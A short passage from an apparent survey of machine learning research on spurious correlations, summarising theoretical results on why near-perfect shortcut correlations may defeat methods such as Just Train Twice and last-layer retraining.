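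Theoretical results give less reason to expect these methods to work when the correlation is nearly perfect. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that, in one model of the problem, gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network learns the shortcut quickly and barely changes the weights for the stable feature. A new last layer would then have little information about the stable feature to use. LaBonte and Muthukumar, who proved that an extreme correlation can suppress the stable feature, point out that Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining both depend on assumptions about what the first network has learned, and that neither assumption yet has a theoretical justification.
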